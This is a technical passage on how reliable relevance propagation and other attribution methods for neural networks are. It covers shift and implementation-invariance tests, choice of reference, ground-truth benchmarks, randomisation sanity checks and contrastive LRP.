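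Omitting the bias in LRP-0 also reintroduces the risk of dividing by a number close to zero. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) outputs 1.01 at x₁ = 2.01 and x₂ = 2, but the two inputs' contributions sum to only 0.01. The inputs then receive scores of about 203 and −202, whereas including the bias gives them scores of 2.01 and −2 and the bias a score of 1.

### Shifting the inputs

Suppose a user subtracts 10 from the data, which moves the zero as converting kelvins to degrees Celsius does. With x′ = x − 10, the threshold function ReLU(x − 10) becomes ReLU(x′), and the input of 11 becomes 1. The input's LRP-0 score changes from 11 to 1, although the function, the case and the output are the same.

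Subtracting 12 turns the function into ReLU(x″ + 2) and the input into −1. LRP-0 gives a score of −1. Alpha-1-beta-0 gives 0 because only the bias contributes positively, so this rule also depends on where the data's zero point is. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give 1 in all three versions, provided the user moves the reference with the data.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran the same test on a trained network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which classified handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1. They built a second network for pixels between −1 and 0 by changing only the first layer's biases to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks had the same weights, gradients and outputs, and both were 98.3% accurate.

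Maps of the gradient alone were identical for the two networks, but maps from LRP, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a reference of zero differed. Part of the change for gradient times input is predictable, because pixels with a value of zero score zero. These pixels are the black background in the first network and the brightest parts of the digit in the second. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over many noisy copies of the image, did not remove the difference.

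Integrated gradients passed this test when its reference was a black image, which the researchers defined as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. It failed when they added a picture of a checkered box, instead of a constant, to every image. The box then appeared in the heatmap, because the uniform reference no longer corresponded to the original black image. Adding the box to the reference as well would restore the original scores, since the path and the difference from the reference would be unchanged. The failure therefore comes from not updating the reference, a setting that LRP-0 does not have.

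One method in the study, PatternAttribution, passed both tests without any choice by the user. It sets its reference points from the covariance between inputs and outputs in the data, which a constant shift does not change. Kindermans and colleagues also suggested normalising the data before training, which removes a constant shift, but they cautioned that this does not guarantee reliable attributions under every transformation.

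### Equivalent networks with different scores

Two networks can compute the same function for every input with different weights and biases. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that an attribution should then give both the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Their example is this pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the inner ReLU. The order changes the intermediate value only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output zero. At (3, 1), both return 1. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that LRP and DeepLIFT give different scores for f and g, while integrated gradients gives the same scores. A hand calculation shows that the result for LRP depends on the rule.

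| Method | Scores for f (x₁, x₂) | Scores for g (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In g without the bias, for instance, the inner neurons have activations of 2 and 1, so they contribute 2 and −1 to the output of 1. The first neuron passes all its relevance to x₁. In f, the inner neurons contribute 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Dividing the output of 1 in that proportion gives 1.5 and −0.5.

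The full version of LRP-0 passes because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, and the gradient depends only on the function. With a non-zero ε, this equality breaks, and two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. With ε = 1, x₁ scores 1.13 in f and 1.00 in g, because the inner neuron's pre-activation is 3 in f and 2 in g.

Alpha-1-beta-0 passes here by luck. Writing s for x₁ + x₂, one can replace the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − s) with

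ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The two expressions are equal for every s. At (1, 1), the three hidden neurons of the new version have activations of 2, 0 and 1. Only the first contributes positively, so it receives the whole output and each input gets 0.5, whereas the inputs get nothing in the original version. LRP-0 gives both inputs zero in either version.

LRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is reasonable if the user wants to know what the internal neurons do, but less so for a heatmap over the inputs, which most readers take as an account of what drove the output. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training can produce either set of weights by chance.

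### Rewriting networks in a standard form

Some of LRP's developers accept the requirement and propose to meet it by changing the network first. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, call this canonization. It replaces the network with one that computes the same function without the components that cause trouble. The main example is batch normalisation. After training, it subtracts a mean μ, multiplies by a factor s and adds a constant c. If it follows a layer with weights w and bias b, a single layer with weights s·w and bias s(b − μ) + c can replace both.

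Merging a layer with the batch normalisation that follows it changes the scores under some rules. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − x₂ and batch normalisation then adds 1, so the result at (3, 1) is 3. Applying alpha-1-beta-0 to the two steps separately splits this result into 2 for the first step and 1 for the bias, and x₁ receives all of the 2. In the merged layer, x₁ contributes 3 and the bias 1, so x₁ receives three quarters of the result, or 2.25.

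The order of the layers can make merging harder. When batch normalisation comes before a convolutional layer that pads the image with zeros, the merged bias would have to differ between the edges and the middle of the image, which a standard convolutional layer can't do. In the image network DenseNet, a ReLU sits between the batch normalisation and the next layer. Pahde and colleagues swapped the two by adjusting the ReLU's threshold, then merged the batch normalisation with the next layer.

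They blurred the highest-scoring regions of each photograph and measured how far the class score dropped, with a larger drop counting as better. For alpha-1-beta-0, merging raised the result from 0.15 to 0.31 on DenseNet-121 but only from 0.35 to 0.36 on VGG-16. On EfficientNet-B0, merging lowered the result for the alpha = 2, beta = 1 composite from 0.29 to 0.20 but slightly improved the other two methods they tried. Merging is therefore usually worth doing, but it does not reliably improve the explanation.

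It also doesn't resolve the original objection, because the networks f and g contain no batch normalisation to merge and the procedure doesn't specify which of them is the standard form. The same is true of the two versions of the saturating function. Pahde and colleagues left transformers to future work. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later proved that a newer LRP rule for products also depends on the implementation.

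### Why the local slope misleads

LRP-0 fails on saturation, thresholds and shifts because it takes the linear function that holds at the actual input and extends it to a reference of zero. The user did not choose this reference, and it may lie in a different linear region from the input.

For the threshold function evaluated at x = 11, the local function is x − 10, which equals −10 at zero, while the true output there is 0. For the saturating function, the local function is the constant 1, and the true output at zero is again 0. In both cases, the bias's relevance equals the local function's value at zero.

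A quick test for any LRP-0 map is to run the network on an input of zeros and compare the output with the total relevance of the biases. If they differ, the slope changes somewhere between the original input and zero, and the input scores do not add up to the change in output from zero. In the threshold example, the scores add up to 11, but the output changed by 1.

The problem does not arise in a ReLU network without biases. Halving every input halves every pre-activation, so no neuron switches on or off on the way to zero. The slope therefore stays the same along the whole path, and LRP-0 exactly matches integrated gradients from zero, as it did in the worked network. Even when LRP-0 passes the test, a score may not correctly predict the effect of removing that input, because removing one input at a time moves the inputs off the straight path to zero, as removing x₁ did in the worked network.

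Alpha-1-beta-0 avoids the jump at the threshold because it does not follow the local slope. But it still measures each input's contribution from zero, so shifting the data changed its score from 1 to 0.

Zero may also be an unrealistic reference. The Lorenz-63 system, which Higgs and colleagues studied, never visits the state with all variables at zero in its long-run behaviour, so attributions in the raw coordinates compare a forecast with an impossible state. Standardising the data makes the average state the reference, but that state may be impossible too.

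### A chosen reference also decides the answer

Letting the user pick the reference avoids the extrapolation, but the scores then depend on that choice. In the saturation example, the output is already 1 at (0.5, 0.5). With that point as the reference, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give both inputs a score of zero, as LRP-0 does. In the threshold example, a reference of 12 gives x = 11 a score of −1.

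*Carefully Choose the Baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2023) showed how much the choice of reference matters in the temperature study from the first section. The network learned from simulated climates to predict the part of the global mean temperature caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases, without natural fluctuations. Besides the three references already described, the researchers used a fourth, the average for 2070 to 2100.

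| Reference | Network's output there | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C |

For the same prediction of 15.4°C, most of the globe had positive scores with the first reference and negative scores with the last. The Himalayas were among the most important regions for the warming since 1850–1880, but not for the difference from zero.

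The choice of reference mattered far more than the choice of method. Integrated gradients gave almost the same maps as Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, when both used the same reference. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to the task being nearly linear, so it may not hold on other tasks. A network with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results to the original, which had two.

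They see the dependence on the reference as an advantage, because they can use different references to answer different scientific questions. The comparison with 2025 was informative even though the scores were small. That year's map had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the attributions did not highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño as a natural fluctuation.

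Standard LRP and gradient times input could not have made these comparisons, because both use zero as the reference. A user could change the reference by subtracting the 1850 to 1880 map from the inputs and adjusting the first layer's biases, as in the shift test. LRP-0 would then multiply the local slope by the difference from that map. However, it would still extrapolate that slope across the whole difference. In the threshold example, moving zero to x = 5 still gives the input a score of 6, although the output changes by 1.

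Choosing a good reference is difficult even when the method allows a choice. For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues think that one reference is enough if it carries no information about any class. Shrikumar and colleagues used many shuffled versions of each DNA sequence as references and averaged the resulting scores. Weather has no obvious neutral state, and Higgs and colleagues list a seasonal average, another forecast and another member of the same ensemble as candidate references. They also warn that the straight path used by integrated gradients can pass through physically meaningless states, even when both ends are realistic.

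## Experiments in which the correct attribution is known

The functions in the previous section were small enough to check by hand, but a trained network with hundreds of inputs is too large for this, and nobody can look up what each input contributed. Some researchers therefore write down a function whose correct attribution follows from its formula, train a network to approximate it, and compare each method's scores with that attribution. Others use images in which they know which object should matter.

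### A climate task built from known functions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values are anomalies, or differences from the seasonal average, so about half of them are negative. Nearby points have correlated values, as in real observations. The network had to predict a sum with one term per grid point:

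F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ consists of six straight segments with random slopes and equals zero at xᵢ = 0. No term involves two inputs, so there is no joint effect to divide between inputs, and grid point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a map of zeros.

A ReLU network with six hidden layers learned the function from 900,000 maps. It explained just over 99% of the variance on the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. For each test map, Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the correlation between a method's 458 scores and the true contributions.

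Gradient times input, LRP-0, integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the correct attribution. The gradient alone averaged almost zero because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. For example, if the slope at a grid point is 2 and the anomaly is −1, the contribution is −2 but the gradient is +2.

The four methods' similar results don't show that they are equally accurate. Suppose one of the functions Cᵢ rises with a slope of 2 until x = 1 and then falls with a slope of −1. At x = 2 the true contribution is 2 − 1 = 1. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores both give 1, while gradient times input and LRP-0 give −1 × 2 = −2. If a network had learned F perfectly, integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores would match the true contributions at every grid point, apart from small numerical errors, and the other two methods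 would not.

Integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores reached only 0.8, so the trained network must differ from F despite its accuracy. This is probably because neighbouring points are correlated, so a network can move part of one point's effect to its neighbours and still predict well. The linear regression has the same problem. Its correct attribution is weight times input, but those scores had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the ground truth. The benchmark therefore measures the combined errors of the model and the attribution method.

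Alpha-1-beta-0 did worse than LRP-0 and got signs wrong. On one map with a positive prediction, it gave positive scores to the whole Atlantic, although the Atlantic lowered the true value. On a map with a negative prediction, none of its scores were positive. Mamalakis and colleagues also compared its scores with the absolute sizes of the true contributions, so that wrong signs would not count against it. The correlation on the first map was still only 0.58, while LRP-0's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the signed contributions.

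Across the test maps, the alpha-1-beta-0 scores matched the absolute contributions better than they matched the positive ones alone, so the rule was also highlighting inputs that lowered the output. An input that lowers the output overall can still raise it along some paths through the network, and alpha-1-beta-0 follows only those paths. The same problem appeared in the worked network with the output 2h₂ − 3h₁, where x₁ lowered the output but received a positive score. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the rule highlighted only positive contributors in a linear model, where each input has only one path.

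### Why a composite did best on a convolutional network

The second test in Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used 500,000 images of circular and square frames. Each image is 65 by 65 pixels, with a value of 1 inside the frames and 0 elsewhere. A network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers learned to tell which shape covered more pixels and was right on more than 99% of the test images. For the "squares" score, the correct attribution is +1 for each pixel in a square frame, −1 for each pixel in a circular frame and 0 for the background.

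| Method | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 in fully connected layers, alpha-1-beta-0 in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same composite with the flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
| LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer | 0.1–0.2 |

These figures are for a few example images. Mamalakis and colleagues report that the composite also ranked first and alpha-1-beta-0 last across many samples, but they give no numbers for that comparison.

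LRP-0 was among the best methods on the climate task, but here the composite did better. The first study did not test such a composite because the climate network had no convolutional layers. Among the methods tested in both studies, LRP-0, gradient times input and integrated gradients again did about equally well, and alpha-1-beta-0 again did worse.

Like Kohlbrenner and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues say the composite succeeds because LRP-0 near the output keeps the classes apart and alpha-1-beta-0 in the layers below limits the noise from gradient shattering. They add that shattering can explain only part of the noise here, because the network has fewer than ten layers.

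The low result for alpha-1-beta-0 comes mostly from the signs of its scores. In one example, the square frames cover 270 pixels and the circular frame covers 180. A map that marked exactly these pixels, all with the same positive score, would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the true attribution. In another example, with 342 circle pixels and 255 square pixels, the correlation would be 0.14. Both values fall in the range that Mamalakis and colleagues measured for alpha-1-beta-0, so the rule may have located the frames almost perfectly.

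The composite's advantage over LRP-0 is harder to interpret because the correct attribution is less certain here than in the climate task. Shape depends on many pixels together, and giving each an equal share is a choice, as it was for min(x₁, x₂). The network also learned only to identify the larger area, and it might rely more on the corners of a square than on its sides. An accurate map would then be uneven and correlate less well with the equal-share attribution than a smooth map would. Leave-one-out scores could have shown how evenly the network relied on the pixels, but the study did not include them.

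The composite also benefited from a background of zeros. Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the shift test from the previous section but subtracted 1 from every pixel. The frame pixels were now 0, so LRP-0, alpha-1-beta-0 and the composite assigned them no relevance. The composite with the flat rule was the only LRP version whose map stayed the same, because the flat rule ignores the input values.

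### References computed from the Lorenz equations

The climate task has no interactions between inputs. The Lorenz-63 system, which Higgs and colleagues used in their August 2026 study, does:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy make the effect of one variable depend on the others. The network receives the three values at one moment and predicts them 0.25 time units later. Its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance.

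Higgs and colleagues calculated the derivatives of the true forecast directly from the equations, without using the network. They then put these derivatives into the formulas of three families of attribution methods:

- **The tangent-linear reference** is the derivative itself, which describes how a small change in a starting value alters the forecast. It corresponds to the plain gradient.
- **The state-weighted reference** multiplies the derivative by the starting value. It corresponds to gradient times input and LRP.
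- **The path-integrated reference** averages the derivative along a straight line from the average state and multiplies it by the distance from that state. It corresponds to integrated gradients and is also the closest match for Shapley values.

The three references differ even for f(x) = x². At x = 3, with zero as the reference point, the derivative is 6, the state-weighted value is 18 and the path-integrated value is 9. All three calculations are exact, but only the path-integrated value equals the change in the output. The state-weighted reference includes the same extrapolation that made LRP-0 fail on the threshold function, so a method can match that reference exactly and still misstate how much an input changed the forecast.

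Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each reference as true only for the family with the same formula. They compared the methods at 500 points, with nine scores per point, one for each input-output pair. For every method except alpha-1-beta-0, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the method's own family, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference from another family. The signs of the scores were less informative, matching those of the method's own reference in 90% to 100% of cases and those of another family's reference in 65% to 76%.

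The correlations with gradient times input mentioned earlier (0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules and 0.68 for alpha-1-beta-0) compare two attributions of the same network, so they measure similarity, not accuracy. When Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations fell to 0.90 and 0.50. Alpha-1-beta-0 therefore also changed the relative sizes of the scores, even though only one layer used it. The result doesn't show how much explanations would differ from gradient times input if every layer used alpha-1-beta-0, though they expect larger differences in more complex models.

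The experiment also supports the suspicion that accurate networks can have inaccurate derivatives. The Lorenz system circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Small errors grow quickly during a crossing, and the network's forecasts were worse there. Yet its attributions generally agreed better with their references there than in the calm parts of the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong sensitivities. A mismatch between the attributions and the equations may therefore come from the network rather than the attribution method.

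### Finding the object that a question asks about

For images, researchers usually know where the evidence should be but not how much each pixel should contribute. *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) introduced a test based on location, which became the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. It contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 solid objects on a grey background. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the correct area is the pixels that show that sphere. The tested network answers 98.2% of the 39,761 such questions correctly.

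The benchmark has two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of total relevance that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The average object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a map that spread relevance evenly would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
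|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-1-beta-0 with the box rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Osman and colleagues report that using the epsilon rule in every layer "performed very poorly", but they give no figure. A composite that used the epsilon rule only in the last three layers and the box rule at the input matched the best version or did slightly worse. Extending the epsilon rule to all the fully connected layers consistently lowered the results.

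Part of the gap between the methods comes from their reference points. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of only 0.27 with a black reference image, but 0.71 with the average colour. Gradient times input also has a black reference, so the grey background can receive relevance. Osman and colleagues expect it would have done better if they had first subtracted the average from the images. But the reference can't be the only problem, because the plain gradient has none and reached only 0.49.

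The scoring procedure also makes the maps look more concentrated than they are. Each pixel has three scores, one per colour channel, and the benchmark combines them into one non-negative number. Osman and colleagues tried ten ways to combine them and reported the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best choice generally involved summing the squares of the scores. If a map gives the object a score of 2 and the background a score of 1, squaring raises the object's share of the relevance from two thirds to four fifths. Osman and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the same questions used for the results above. LRP kept its lead on a separate set of harder questions, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 on the strictest definition of the correct objects, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.39 for gradient times input.

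These tests assume that the network uses the right object. In one example, the network answered "brown" to a question about a yellow ball, and the heatmaps highlighted a brown cylinder. The heatmaps scored zero, although they had probably revealed the network's mistake. Osman and colleagues therefore excluded wrong answers. Even when the answer is correct, the network might use something outside the object, such as its shadow when the question is about shape. To check this, Osman and colleagues evaluated only questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The mass accuracy of the best LRP version rose from 0.85 to 0.87, so shadows probably had little effect on the result.

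### Bounding boxes in photographs

Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran a similar test on real photographs, using rectangles people had drawn around the labelled objects. They divided the share of positive relevance inside the rectangle by the rectangle's share of the image area. If a rectangle covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the positive relevance, the score is 2. Spreading the relevance evenly gives a score of 1.

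| Method | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, alpha = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha = 2, beta = 1 in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 or 1.80 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The results for LRP-0 also apply to gradient times input, because the networks use ReLUs. The epsilon rule gave the same results as LRP-0. The paper lists the alpha = 2 rule twice for ImageNet, with different values, and one of these entries probably belongs to a composite that is missing from the list.

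The composites did best overall, while LRP-0 did better than alpha-1-beta-0 on PASCAL VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the PASCAL VOC result to the photographs, which often show objects from several classes. Alpha-1-beta-0 tends to highlight them all, whereas ImageNet photographs have only one labelled class. They attribute LRP-0's worse result on ImageNet to gradient shattering, which was more severe because the network had 21 layers instead of 13. Both explanations are plausible, but the photographs and the network changed at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

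CLEVR-XAI scenes also contain several objects, yet alpha-1-beta-0 usually highlighted the right one. This may be because the question enters the network before the last seven layers and can change which neurons are active. Alpha-1-beta-0 uses those activations, so its attributions can depend on the question. In an ordinary classifier, the activations are the same whichever class one chooses to explain.

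The composites' lead also depends partly on the weighting, which divides by the size of the box and so gives small objects more influence. Without this division, the alpha = 1 composite put 69.0% of its positive relevance inside the boxes on ImageNet, slightly less than the 69.9% when alpha-1-beta-0 was used in every layer. Spreading the relevance evenly over the picture would have put 54.7% inside the boxes, because many of the objects fill most of the picture.

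Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked whether the networks relied on the objects by covering either the object or the background with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background, especially when the object was small. This supports using the boxes to compare averages, but it doesn't show that the background is irrelevant in every photograph. For example, an accurate map of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would do badly on this test.

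### Location, sign and amount

A map can highlight the right object and still give its parts the wrong scores. The first section gave two ways to divide an output of 2 between two features, as 3 and −1 or as 1.5 and 0.5. If both features lie on the object, either division has perfect mass accuracy. A map that gave all the relevance to the second feature would too, even though that feature lowered the output.

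Alpha-1-beta-0 does much better on CLEVR-XAI than in signed regression, mainly because CLEVR-XAI removes the signs before scoring and its correct answer is an area. The bounding-box test counts only positive relevance, so it ignores where a method places negative evidence. Neither measure penalizes a rule that produces smooth, positive maps for discarding the signs. The signs matter in the climate task, where inputs raise and lower the output by different amounts and the prediction itself can be negative. In the frames task, the all-positive map that correlated at only 0.19 with the signed truth would get a perfect score for location.

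None of the experiments tests the overall size of the scores. Correlations and shares stay the same when every score doubles, so a rule whose scores added up to twice the output would do just as well. Users have to check the total separately.

Higgs and colleagues recommend avoiding alpha-1-beta-0 for regression with signed outputs. They consider it more natural for the radar study in the first section, where the output can't be negative and the researchers wanted to explain unusually high values. A non-negative output removes the risk that the rule reverses every sign, but the rule may still give a positive score to an input that lowers the prediction, as it did for the Atlantic in the climate task.

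## Tests that randomise the network or change the explained class

The experiments in the previous section needed tasks with a known answer, but another kind of test works on any network. It changes something that affects the output, such as the weights or the class to explain, and checks whether the attribution changes too. If a heatmap for "cat" stays the same after someone replaces the weights that produced the "cat" score, it can't be explaining that score. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, since an inaccurate heatmap can also change.

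### Replacing the weights from the output down

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that gives the last layer of a trained network random weights, then the last two layers, and so on until every layer is random. Each step compares the new map with the original. The measures include the rank correlation between the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

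The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation did not. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method whose maps don't change can't help anyone debug a model. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures that look much like some heatmaps.

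"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test LRP directly, but its results for gradient times input also apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks. A bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised. Yet the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original ones fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. For pixel values of 0, 0, 5 and 5, derivatives of 1, −2, 3 and −1 give scores of 0, 0, 15 and −5, while derivatives of −1, 1, −2 and 2 give 0, 0, −10 and 10. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, so a reader who looked only at the outline would miss that the signs have flipped.

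### Methods that ignored the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to LRP and related methods. They used 200 validation images and three networks: a small one with six layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small images, and the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured three things:

- **Changing the class.** They explained the correct class and a random one, and compared the two maps using SSIM.
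- **Randomising the weights.** They followed Adebayo and colleagues, again using SSIM. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed every sign in a map, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher value.
- **Randomising the relevance.** They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, propagated it down, and repeated this with other random numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two sets of scores differ only in scale.

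Most of the methods failed, including alpha-1-beta-0, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and Guided Backpropagation. PatternAttribution also failed, although it had passed the shift tests described earlier. When the explained class changed, the failing methods' maps had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that passed. The failing methods' maps also stayed similar after Sixt and colleagues randomised some of the convolutional layers.

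In one example, Sixt and colleagues used alpha-1-beta-0 on VGG-16 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same photograph. The two maps looked identical. After scaling both to between 0 and 1, they measured the L1 norm of the difference as 0.000371.

The third measure gave the clearest results for the LRP rules:

| Rule | Did different relevance vectors converge to the same map? |
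|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | Yes, and among the fastest; the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the small network |
| Alpha = 2, beta = 1 | Yes, with a similarity of at least 0.99 |
| Alpha = 5, beta = 4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |

Raising alpha to 5 also made the maps noisier, so it offers no easy way out.

Sixt and colleagues suggest reasons why more users had not noticed the problem. When a heatmap looks strange, it is easy to blame the network. Most images in the standard collections also show only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights something sensible. The problem may do little harm in some tasks, and they mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and a scan rarely contains evidence for a competing diagnosis.

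### Why the classes end up with the same map

Under alpha-1-beta-0, each neuron divides its relevance into shares between 0 and 1. The shares for a layer form a matrix with one column for each upper neuron and one row for each lower neuron. Suppose that a network has two neurons in every layer, and that its three layers have these matrices, starting at the output (a semicolon separates the rows):

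C = [0.6, 0.2; 0.4, 0.8]

B = [0.8, 0.3; 0.2, 0.7]

A = [0.7, 0.4; 0.3, 0.6]

The top two neurons stand for "cat" and "dog". Starting with a relevance of 1 at either neuron gives the following scores:

| After layer | Scores for "cat" | Scores for "dog" | Gap in the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.06 |

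The two explanations start with nothing in common and end up almost equal. Each layer mixes the relevance, and because no share is negative, the mixing can only shrink the gap between them or leave it unchanged. If every layer multiplied the gap by 0.4, ten layers would reduce it to about 0.0001 of its original size.

The last row also contains the columns of the product A·B·C. As the chain gets longer, the columns become multiples of a single column, so the product becomes a rank-one matrix. Any relevance from above then produces the same map multiplied by one number. Software usually normalises a map before displaying it, which removes the number but keeps its sign. The map still depends on the image and the lower layers, but the last layers, which determine the class, no longer affect it.

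Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices has rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Orthogonal columns belong to neurons that send relevance to entirely different neurons below. The identity matrix, for example, has orthogonal columns and passes each neuron's relevance straight down, so multiplying by it repeatedly never mixes relevance from different neurons.

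The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so it isn't enough on its own to show that a particular map from a real network has converged. But in simulations with matrices about the size of those in VGG-16, chains of non-negative matrices converged to the limits of floating-point precision after only seven steps. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron connects only to a small patch. If the patches don't overlap, as in a convolution that covers one position at a time, each location converges separately.

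### Why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT escape

In a layer without biases, the shares under LRP-0 also add up to 1, but they can be negative or greater than 1. In the worked network, h₁ passes 2 times its relevance to x₁ and −1 times to x₂, while h₂ passes 0.67 and 0.33 times its relevance. The shares passed to x₁ differ by 1.33, so this layer widens the gap between two explanations by a third. Under alpha-1-beta-0, h₁ passes shares of 1 and 0, and h₂ again passes 0.67 and 0.33, so the gap shrinks to a third of its original size.

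Negative shares remove the condition that makes convergence inevitable, but a rule that has them can still converge, as the rule with alpha = 2 and beta = 1 did.

DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative scores, but a negative weight can turn a negative score into a positive one, or the reverse. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange to test whether it explained DeepLIFT's success. Each total then passed through its own chain of matrices, and DeepLIFT failed by converging, as other methods had. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because they changed nothing else.

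Composites only partly avoid convergence. On VGG-16, LRP-0 keeps the relevance for different classes distinct in the fully connected layers, but it begins to converge once the alpha-beta rule is applied in the convolutional layers. The later layers can therefore change how strong each area of the map is, but not the details within it. In Sixt and Landgraf's example, the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, so the class can only rescale the map on an 8 by 8 grid.

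The composite can separate a cat from a dog in different parts of a photograph, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues found, but it cannot show which details of the cat mattered. ResNet-50 loses even this coarse separation because it averages over all positions before its final layer. The backward pass then gives every position the same starting vector, so the composite converges across the whole image.

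### Subtracting the map for the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that LRP gave almost identical maps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the box rule at the input layer and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the layers above it. Even the maps for ten classes chosen at random from the network's 100 highest-scoring classes were nearly the same as the map for its top-scoring class.

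Their repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second map from the first and sets negative results to zero:

R = max(0, R(class) − R(opposite))

Contrastive LRP defines the opposite of the target class in two ways. One spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the weights into the target's output neuron. The maps for the target and its opposite start with the same total relevance, so subtracting the second from the first cancels what they share. In the matrix example, subtracting the "dog" scores from the "cat" scores leaves 0.06 and −0.06, and setting the negative value to zero gives a final map of 0.06 and 0. With a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while the contrastive version highlighted only the animal that matched the class being explained.

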